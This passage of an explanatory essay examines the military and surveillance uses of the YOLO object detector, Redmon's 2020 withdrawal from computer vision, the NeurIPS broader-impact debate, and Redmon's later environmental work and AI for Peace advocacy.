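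A reader cannot tell from an acknowledgement of this kind what the funder hoped to get. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) looked for evidence of the Defense Department's aims in its calls for proposals. They started with 46,175 funding calls from a government database, kept those from the Defense Department, and ended up with 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They used search and clustering software to find relevant calls, then read a selection closely.

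They found that calls for "basic research" often pointed researchers towards military goals. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, defines basic research as work without specific applications in mind, but requires a connection to long-term national security needs. Its aims include new military capabilities and training students for the defence workforce. The Army suggested in one call that research on laser sensing could support artillery targeting. The Navy's research office invited proposals on AI for "future naval applications" in a programme that combined basic and applied research.

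Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room", because they can think of their work as unconnected to its eventual use. Applicants also learn to describe their problems in the military's terms to improve their chances of funding.

The quotations support the claim that these programmes had military aims, but Widder and colleagues did not measure how common such language is across all the calls, and they describe their results as indicative. A call also records what an agency wanted, and researchers may deliver something else. The Navy did not need to fund YOLO to benefit from it, because Redmon made the code public. Refusing the grant therefore might not have prevented military use of YOLO, although the money may have helped the research happen sooner.

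The Pentagon had mixed views of deep learning, the approach YOLO uses. In the basic research programmes that Widder and colleagues followed over time, funding calls from 2017 and 2018 cited deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several excluded it altogether. The calls began to describe it as promising only after about 2020, and they still listed many of the same weaknesses.

The US Defense Department's Project Maven used AI to analyse imagery from military drones, and Google withdrew from it after thousands of employees protested. Xnor.ai, a start-up that Ali Farhadi co-founded, also worked on Maven until Apple bought the company and ended its involvement, according to The Information's *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition* (2020). The claim about Apple's decision comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

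The work on Maven, a military imaging project, would have suited Xnor.ai. GeekWire describes identifying objects in images as one of the main uses of the company's technology, which ran on small devices rather than in data centres. Xnor.ai connects one of YOLO's authors to Maven, but this does not show that Maven used YOLO.

### What a detector adds to surveillance

A detector can draw a box around a person in an image, but identifying that person requires another system, such as face recognition. YOLO processes each image separately, so recording one person's path requires additional software to link the boxes from frame to frame. Redmon and colleagues noted that on a webcam YOLO nevertheless "functions like a tracking system", as the boxes follow people around.

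Detection is still a useful first step in surveillance because it reduces hours of video to a list of people and vehicles with times and positions, so no one has to watch all of it. Cheap, fast detection could therefore make it practical to monitor many more cameras.

The largest body of evidence on this subject concerns computer vision as a whole. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues linked more than 19,000 research papers to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The papers came from three decades of CVPR, up to 2020, a period in which the original YOLO paper appeared. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025.

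Kalluri's team read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely and recorded what kinds of data each technology extracted. They report that 90% extracted data about humans, although the counts in their chart add up to 176 out of 200, or 88%. The data concerned human bodies or body parts, such as faces, in 68% of cases. Only 1% dealt exclusively with things other than humans. Another 11% referred only to "objects", "images" or similar, without making clear whether these included people.

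Redmon and colleagues consistently call YOLO an object detector, but "person" is one of the classes it detects, and the only one they tested on paintings. The word "object" can make a technology for finding people sound more neutral than it is.

Kalluri and colleagues searched the patents in the full collection for words that indicate surveillance. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by surveillance patents rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold.

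The fivefold figure reflects growth in both the number of papers with patent citations and the share of those papers cited in surveillance patents. Judging by the sample sizes that Kalluri and colleagues give, the number grew about 3.5 times, from 664 in the 1990s to 2,327 in the 2010s. The share grew about 1.6 times, and 3.5 × 1.6 = 5.6. Most of the increase therefore comes from growth in patented computer vision generally, though the shift towards surveillance is also substantial.

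The shares of papers linked to surveillance depend on how many patents cite each paper, because a paper counts if even one of those patents is a surveillance patent. Roughly half the patents in the collection, more than 11,000, are surveillance patents. If each citing patent independently had a 50% chance of being a surveillance patent, a paper cited by five patents would have about a 97% chance of counting (1 − 0.5⁵). The share of papers that count can therefore be high even if the share of surveillance patents is much lower.

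A more basic objection is to how Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance. They treat it, at its most general, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. This covers a secret police camera but could also cover a car that brakes for a pedestrian. A patent may also mention security as one possible use in a long list, and many patents never lead to a product.

Kalluri and colleagues reasonably argue that a technology can matter before anyone misuses it, citing surveillance studies research which holds that the mere possibility of monitoring can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. They also rely on what researchers and inventors wrote about their own work, which makes it harder to dismiss the results as unforeseen misuse. The study gives strong evidence that computer vision is largely about observing people, but weaker evidence about how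 much of it is used for harmful surveillance.

It does not measure YOLO's share, and neither does Ultralytics' policy, which allows the company to approve large-scale surveillance and police tracking but names no customers. Ultralytics presumably expects some requests for such uses, since it set up a review for them, but the review is not evidence of a particular deployment.

### The military case for computer vision

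Ukraine's forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, according to *Smart weapons* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). More than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI, and the ministry wants every drone on the front line to have it.

The ministry argues mainly that electronic warfare disrupts satellite navigation and the radio link between a drone and its operator. Computer vision can replace satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored maps. It can also keep a drone on course towards a chosen target after the link fails.

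A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about striking what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. Mex was certain that the drone would not have reached it without the additional guidance. This is good evidence that guidance can help under jamming, though one successful mission cannot establish how often it does. Because the example concerns reaching a target, it is little evidence of whether software can tell one kind of target from another.

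The ministry's count of 70 systems covers AI and computer vision in general, so some of the systems may contain nothing like YOLO. Navigating by landmarks does not require a detector that names objects, and neither does following a target that a human has already selected.

Another argument for automatic detection is that it reduces the operator's workload by drawing attention to vehicles that a tired person might miss in a long video. The ministry adds that a human operator makes the final decision about which target to attack. But if the drone continues on its own after losing contact, the operator can no longer call off the attack.

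### How well it works

Avengers Labs, the ministry's platform for training military AI models, has 5 million labelled battlefield frames. According to the ministry, the system detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in the video streams of one Ukrainian command system, taking 2.2 seconds per item. A modern YOLO needs only a few milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card, so the 2.2 seconds presumably include more than one pass through a network.

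The 70% figure is recall, so the system misses about three in ten. The ministry does not give the precision. A system that finds 70 of 100 vehicles has the same recall whether it raises 10 false alarms or 700. False alarms waste a human analyst's time, and they could kill people if the system is part of a weapon that selects its own targets.

The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, was cautious about battlefield AI more generally. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, which it published in June 2025, described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop and deploy drones with AI. Ukraine's later count of systems in use suggests that adoption has since become broad, but it does not measure their reliability.

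Widder and colleagues question whether even object recognition is a solved problem in war, particularly for ordinary civilian objects. A tank has a distinctive shape, but a box in someone's hands could contain almost anything. A detector trained to find boxes would not identify the contents, however accurately it located the box.

### Which detector is inside?

Some published military prototypes use YOLO. For a Ukrainian bachelor's thesis, *Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV*, Solovei (2025) trained the smallest version of YOLOv8 to recognize tanks and other armoured vehicles from a drone. Solovei combined public sets of labelled images, many of poor quality, and added pictures of civilians and civilian vehicles because of ethical concerns. The thesis shows that a student could adapt YOLO to a military task with public data, but not that any army adopted the result.

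The evidence for weapons in the field is less specific. In late 2025 the German newspaper Bild analysed strike videos from Ukraine's Azov corps, according to benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025). The drone's display marks potential targets with green boxes. These look like YOLO's output, but boxes from SSD, Faster R-CNN or a detection transformer would look much the same.

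Examining a captured drone does not necessarily reveal which detector it runs either. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that Ukrainian military intelligence had published the components of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that the agency says can search for and select targets on its own. The drone carries a Chinese minicomputer with a processor module from the American company Nvidia, general-purpose hardware that can run many different detectors. Identifying the model would require the software or documents from its developers.

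TechRadar later described similar hardware in a second Russian drone, the Molniya. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, took it as a sign that navigation, target selection and attack would all become autonomous. TechRadar cautioned that there was no independent confirmation. Both accounts of Russian capabilities come from Ukraine, which has direct access to the wreckage but is a party to the war.

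Ukrainian companies are also developing AI software that works across different types of drone, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* by CSIS, another US think tank. This makes it even harder to infer the detector from the aircraft, because two identical drones may run different models, and an update can replace the model without visibly changing the drone.

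None of these accounts of fielded weapons mentions YOLO. Some of the weapons may well use it, because it is freely available and well suited to small computers. But so are several of its rivals, and some developers may have trained models of their own.

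## Redmon's withdrawal from computer vision and the arguments about it

Redmon published their doubts about computer vision almost two years before announcing that they had stopped working on it. The announcement started an argument about what researchers owe the public, and several of the replies to Redmon are still common in debates about military AI. Redmon has since returned to the field to work on environmental monitoring.

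### What Redmon said from 2018 to 2020

Redmon and Farhadi end the YOLOv3 report of April 2018 by asking what people will do with detectors now that they exist. They note that many vision researchers work at Google and Facebook, and joke that at least these companies would never harvest and sell anyone's personal information. They make a similar joke about the other big funder of vision research, the military, and its record of killing people with new technology. In a footnote, Redmon discloses funding from the Office of Naval Research and Google, so the jokes were also about Redmon's own funding.

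At this point Redmon was not telling anyone to stop. The report expresses hope that most people use computer vision for things like counting zebras in a national park. It concludes that researchers have a responsibility to consider the harm their work might do and look for ways to reduce it. The newsletter Import AI (2018) took the passage as a sign that the researchers understood bad actors would also use such a broadly useful tool.

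Redmon also spoke about drones in 2018, in *Computers can see. Now what?*, a talk at TEDxGateway in Mumbai. According to the talk's official description, the military's interest in computer vision for drone warfare led Redmon to question research that "reinforces harmful structures of power". *Code No Evil*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Redmon saying they had been "horrified" to learn that the US Army used their algorithms to help battlefield drones track targets.

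This claim about military use is more specific than the public accounts of weapons in Ukraine, which do not name the detector. But it is second-hand and does not identify the drone or the algorithm, and the description of the talk mentions only interest. The claim could refer to a trial or to a system that soldiers used in combat.

Redmon told the story again in November 2019 on *Training Computers to See*, an episode of the podcast Raw Data. Its producers write that people had used his work in ways he had "never envisioned", some of which might be deadly.

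Redmon announced the withdrawal on Twitter on 20 February 2020, in a post that The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reproduces: "I stopped doing CV research because I saw the impact my work was having." Redmon added that they had loved the work but could no longer ignore the military applications and privacy concerns.

Redmon had probably stopped computer vision research well before the post. In *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, a note on a later talk, Redmon (2026) describes leaving AI research after YOLOv3, and the publication list on the same website has nothing between 2018 and 2026. By the time of the post, Redmon was a graduate student in a programming languages and software engineering lab.

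### The exchange about broader impact

Redmon wrote the post during an argument about a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Papers submitted in 2020 had to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and its good and bad consequences for society. Under the call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, the conference could also reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

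Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* reports that Maria Skoularidou, a PhD student at Cambridge, then suggested that the statements might help authors see whether their work was worth submitting. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should not submit for this reason. Redmon replied by citing their own decision to stop computer vision research.

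That reply does not quite answer Grosse, because leaving a field is different from withholding a paper. Redmon came closer to an answer when discussing facial recognition. According to Synced, Redmon thought it had more downside than upside, and that nobody would develop it if enough researchers considered its broader impact. *Code No Evil* quotes Redmon's phrase "almost no upside and enormous downside risk" but wrongly applies it to computer vision as a whole. The error makes Redmon's position look more extreme than it was, and would make their later return to the field look like a reversal.

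Grosse also argued that predicting the effects of AI on society takes expertise, so professional researchers and organisations should do it instead of a paper's authors. There is a good case for this, because a general-purpose detector has a very wide range of possible uses, and training in machine learning does not teach people to forecast how armies or police forces will behave. Authors also stand to benefit from a favourable forecast. YOLO is some evidence for this view, since its authors mentioned only civilian uses in 2016 and Redmon apparently did not foresee the lethal ones.

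Redmon answered that it was "a really bad argument" to say researchers need not think about the impact of their work because it is hard and other people can do it for them. He put Grosse's view more bluntly than Grosse had, but he identified a real problem with leaving the matter to specialists. They may see a technology only after researchers publish it, and by then, as with YOLO, anyone can download the code and the trained weights. Some uses are also not that hard to predict. The Navy had helped pay for YOLO, so an author who had to write about possible harms could have considered military ones.

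### What became of the NeurIPS requirement

At NeurIPS, authors wrote the impact statements, and reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the advisers received 13 papers in 2020. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data sets.

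These cases partly answer Grosse, because they suggest that ethical review can stop technically strong papers. They are less relevant to YOLO, because a reviewer can see a problematic data set in the paper itself, whereas the possible harm from YOLO lay in what other people would later do with a sound general method.

Many authors do not seem to have taken the statements very seriously. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) cites a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the 2020 conference. The respondents expressed "nonchalance" about the statement and called it a "burden", although most had spent less than two hours on it. The sample is small, but it gives some reason to doubt Skoularidou's hope that writing a statement would make authors reconsider their work.

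NeurIPS dropped the separate section after one year. The 2021 chairs consulted authors and others in the field, then introduced a checklist that also covers topics such as reproducibility. According to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), the guidance still suggested that researchers discuss negative effects on society, but let them decide how. CVPR, the conference that published the original YOLO paper, adapted the NeurIPS ethics guidelines in 2022. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) quotes CVPR as saying that it "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work, which is weaker than NeurIPS's 2020 rule.

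### Staying in the field, or moving within it

Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, argued that Redmon could have used their respected position to raise awareness instead of abandoning the research. *Code No Evil* likewise suggests that opting out may be less effective than shaping the field from within.

Facial recognition provides some evidence for this view. In June 2020, Import AI (2020) reported that Western AI companies were changing what they sold, and listed several years of research into bias in facial recognition as one of the main reasons. The first influential project, Gender Shades, tested commercial systems and found harmful biases in all of them. Such research requires an understanding of the technology, and a field may produce less of it if its most worried members leave.

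But Redmon had been making the technology faster and more accurate, which is different from testing it for harm. They had also tried raising awareness from inside the field, in the YOLOv3 report and the TEDx talk. Leaving drew new attention to those warnings, since both The Decoder and *Code No Evil* used them to explain the decision.

Speaking up from within the field is also harder for people without Redmon's reputation. *Abstracted Away* (2026) includes an account by graduate students who saw reports of military uses of computer vision while the research discussions around them emphasised the benefits. They worried that working to improve AI would make them complicit. When they raised this with more established researchers, the advice reflected the constraints of the dominant research agendas.

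Others suggested that Redmon move to a field such as medical imaging, which would have put the same skills to plainly valuable use. The objection is that methods developed for one purpose can be used for another, so a better way of finding tumours might also be a better way of finding tanks. The same students point to the work of Kalluri and colleagues, which linked computer vision papers to surveillance patents, as evidence that research with a benign purpose can also serve oppression.

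That objection seems right about methods but weaker about finished models. YOLO's published weights could detect people and cars, so a surveillance operator could use them immediately. Someone who wanted to watch a street with a tumour detector would first have to collect street images and retrain it. Choosing a benign application can therefore make misuse slower and more expensive, though it doesn't prevent it.

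### "Others will build it anyway"

The Decoder commented that Redmon's departure would certainly not hold back AI research. Alexey Bochkovskiy and his colleagues seemed to confirm this when they released YOLOv4 nine weeks after Redmon's post.

YOLOv4 shows that the project did not depend on Redmon. He was easy to replace because the code was public and its licences let anyone build on it. But the nine weeks between his announcement and YOLOv4's release are a poor measure of how quickly the field made up for his departure. Bochkovskiy had a draft ready by early April, so he and his colleagues had probably begun before the announcement and might have released the same detector if Redmon had stayed. Nobody knows what Redmon would have built, or whether it would have improved surveillance or weapons.

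The argument also weakens one of the main objections to quitting, because if other people will do the same research just as well, the world loses little of the research's benefit when one person leaves. Someone who believes this can still want Redmon to stay as a critic, but not because the field needs Redmon's detectors.

A person may refuse to work on a weapon because they do not want to take part in killing, even if a colleague will do it instead. Redmon's post is consistent with either this reasoning or a concern about outcomes, since "the impact my work was having" refers both to the consequences and to his own part in them.

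Researchers who refuse to do certain work are harder to replace if many refuse together. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey that asked machine learning researchers about military work, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The average was −1.3 for lethal autonomous weapons, −0.3 for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 0.5 for military logistics. Broad refusal therefore looks more plausible for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Refusal would be even harder to organise for a detector like YOLO, which its authors presented as a general tool.

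### OlmoEarth

Redmon is now a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research organisation in Seattle, and works on machine learning for the environment. The institute announced OlmoEarth, a family of models for analysing satellite data, in 2025 (Ai2, *OlmoEarth*, 2025). *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the paper, appeared at CVPR in 2026. Redmon is one of six authors credited with an equal contribution to the modelling, and Ali Farhadi, who co-wrote all the YOLO papers with Redmon, is also an author.

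OlmoEarth is a foundation model, meaning it first learns general patterns and users then adapt it to their own task. Its training data covers 285,288 places around the world, each a square 2.56 kilometres on a side, with up to 12 monthly sets of images from one year. The training program divides the images into patches, hides some, and has the model predict the hidden ones from the rest. Hiding patches at random would make this too easy, because a patch of forest looks much like the patch next to it, or like itself a month later. The program therefore sometimes hides all the data from one group of a satellite's wavelength bands.

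The model predicts a list of numbers computed from the missing pixels, because predicting the pixels themselves tends to teach it less useful features. In some earlier methods, a second network that was also learning produced these numbers, and training could collapse. In the extreme case, both networks give the same output for every image, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Herzog and colleagues replaced the second network with a random formula that stays fixed throughout training, so the numbers can't drift in this way.

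The team compared OlmoEarth with 12 other foundation models, partly on data from organisations that use satellite images in their work. OlmoEarth did best on 15 of 24 tasks when the model was left unchanged, and on 19 of 29 when the team retrained it for each task. The team wants non-profits to be able to use such models without a large engineering staff. Ai2's *The OlmoEarth Platform* (2026) lists governments and NGOs among the users, and deforestation, food security and wildfire risk as applications.

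OlmoEarth raises fewer privacy concerns than YOLO. Each pixel in its training images is 10 metres across, so a car is about half a pixel long and a person is invisible. Military uses are easier to imagine, since a 200-metre ship would be 20 pixels long. The resolution does not seem to have been an ethical choice, because the team also tried adding images at 2.5 metres per pixel and found no significant improvement.

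Ai2 also releases the model under its own OlmoEarth Artifact License and intends people to follow its Responsible Use Guidelines. According to Voxel51, a company that makes software for managing image data, the licence bars use by the military and extractive industries. Redmon's YOLO licences had no such restriction. Ai2 would still struggle to enforce the licence against an army that downloaded the weights, just as Ultralytics would with its own policy, but a law-abiding company has a clear reason not to build the model into a weapon.

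Redmon has in effect followed the advice to move to a more benign field, though they chose environmental work over medicine. This is consistent with the reasons they gave for leaving, which concerned military use and privacy rather than computer vision itself.

### From leaving to organising

On 26 April 2026, Redmon gave the first keynote at AI for Peace, a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR in Rio de Janeiro. The organisers wrote in their announcement, AI for Peace (2025), that the main machine learning conferences had no formal space for researchers to discuss the weaponization of their work. They wanted to show more clearly how research comes to be used by militaries, and to learn from older debates in nuclear physics and genetics.

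Redmon's talk was called "The Real AI Alignment Problem". "AI alignment" usually means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Redmon describes the talk as a summary of what they thought about and investigated after leaving AI research, and credits the ideas to other people. The AI for Peace programme also lists Redmon, David Gray Widder and two other speakers on a closing panel about organising and how scientists should respond.

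The workshop was designed to include only some views of military AI. Its call for submissions excluded work that promoted or improved weapons, so a Ukrainian engineer could not have presented a better guidance system there. It also excluded defence research without a critical, ethical or governance perspective.

In *The implicated scientist*, a paper presented at the workshop, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue for collective action. They borrow the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of the "implicated subject", someone who contributes to or benefits from an unjust system without directly causing the injustice or controlling the system. They argue that AI researchers are in this position with respect to weapons, because military agencies and technology companies use their results and in return provide grants, salaries and status. Their stated purpose is to find ways of changing the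 system rather than to assign guilt.

They recommend refusing military money where possible, joining unions and campaigns, and supporting protests by technology workers. They recognise that a tenured professor can take risks that an international student cannot. Refusal may be expensive. They cite an estimate that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, and made up 95% of all federal AI funding.

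Collective refusal is a better answer than individual resignation to the claim that others will build the technology anyway, but its record is mixed. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia acknowledge that protests by Google's workers over Project Maven only slowed the company's move towards military work, and Google, like Amazon, later agreed to provide cloud computing to Israel's government and armed forces. But they credit a workers' campaign with helping to make Microsoft reduce its ties with the Israeli military.

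Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue partly from the belief that killing a person is always a profound and irreparable harm. Many people who support arming Ukraine would agree, but add that a country under attack may lose more lives without good weapons. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia do not weigh that possibility, so they make a more persuasive case for researchers' duty to find out how their work is used than for refusing all military work.

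Volokhova has since joined the organisers of a second edition at NeurIPS 2026. Garcia, Impett and colleagues describe its subject in *AI for Peace* as the adaptation of machine learning for military use, potentially without the knowledge or consent of the researchers who developed it.
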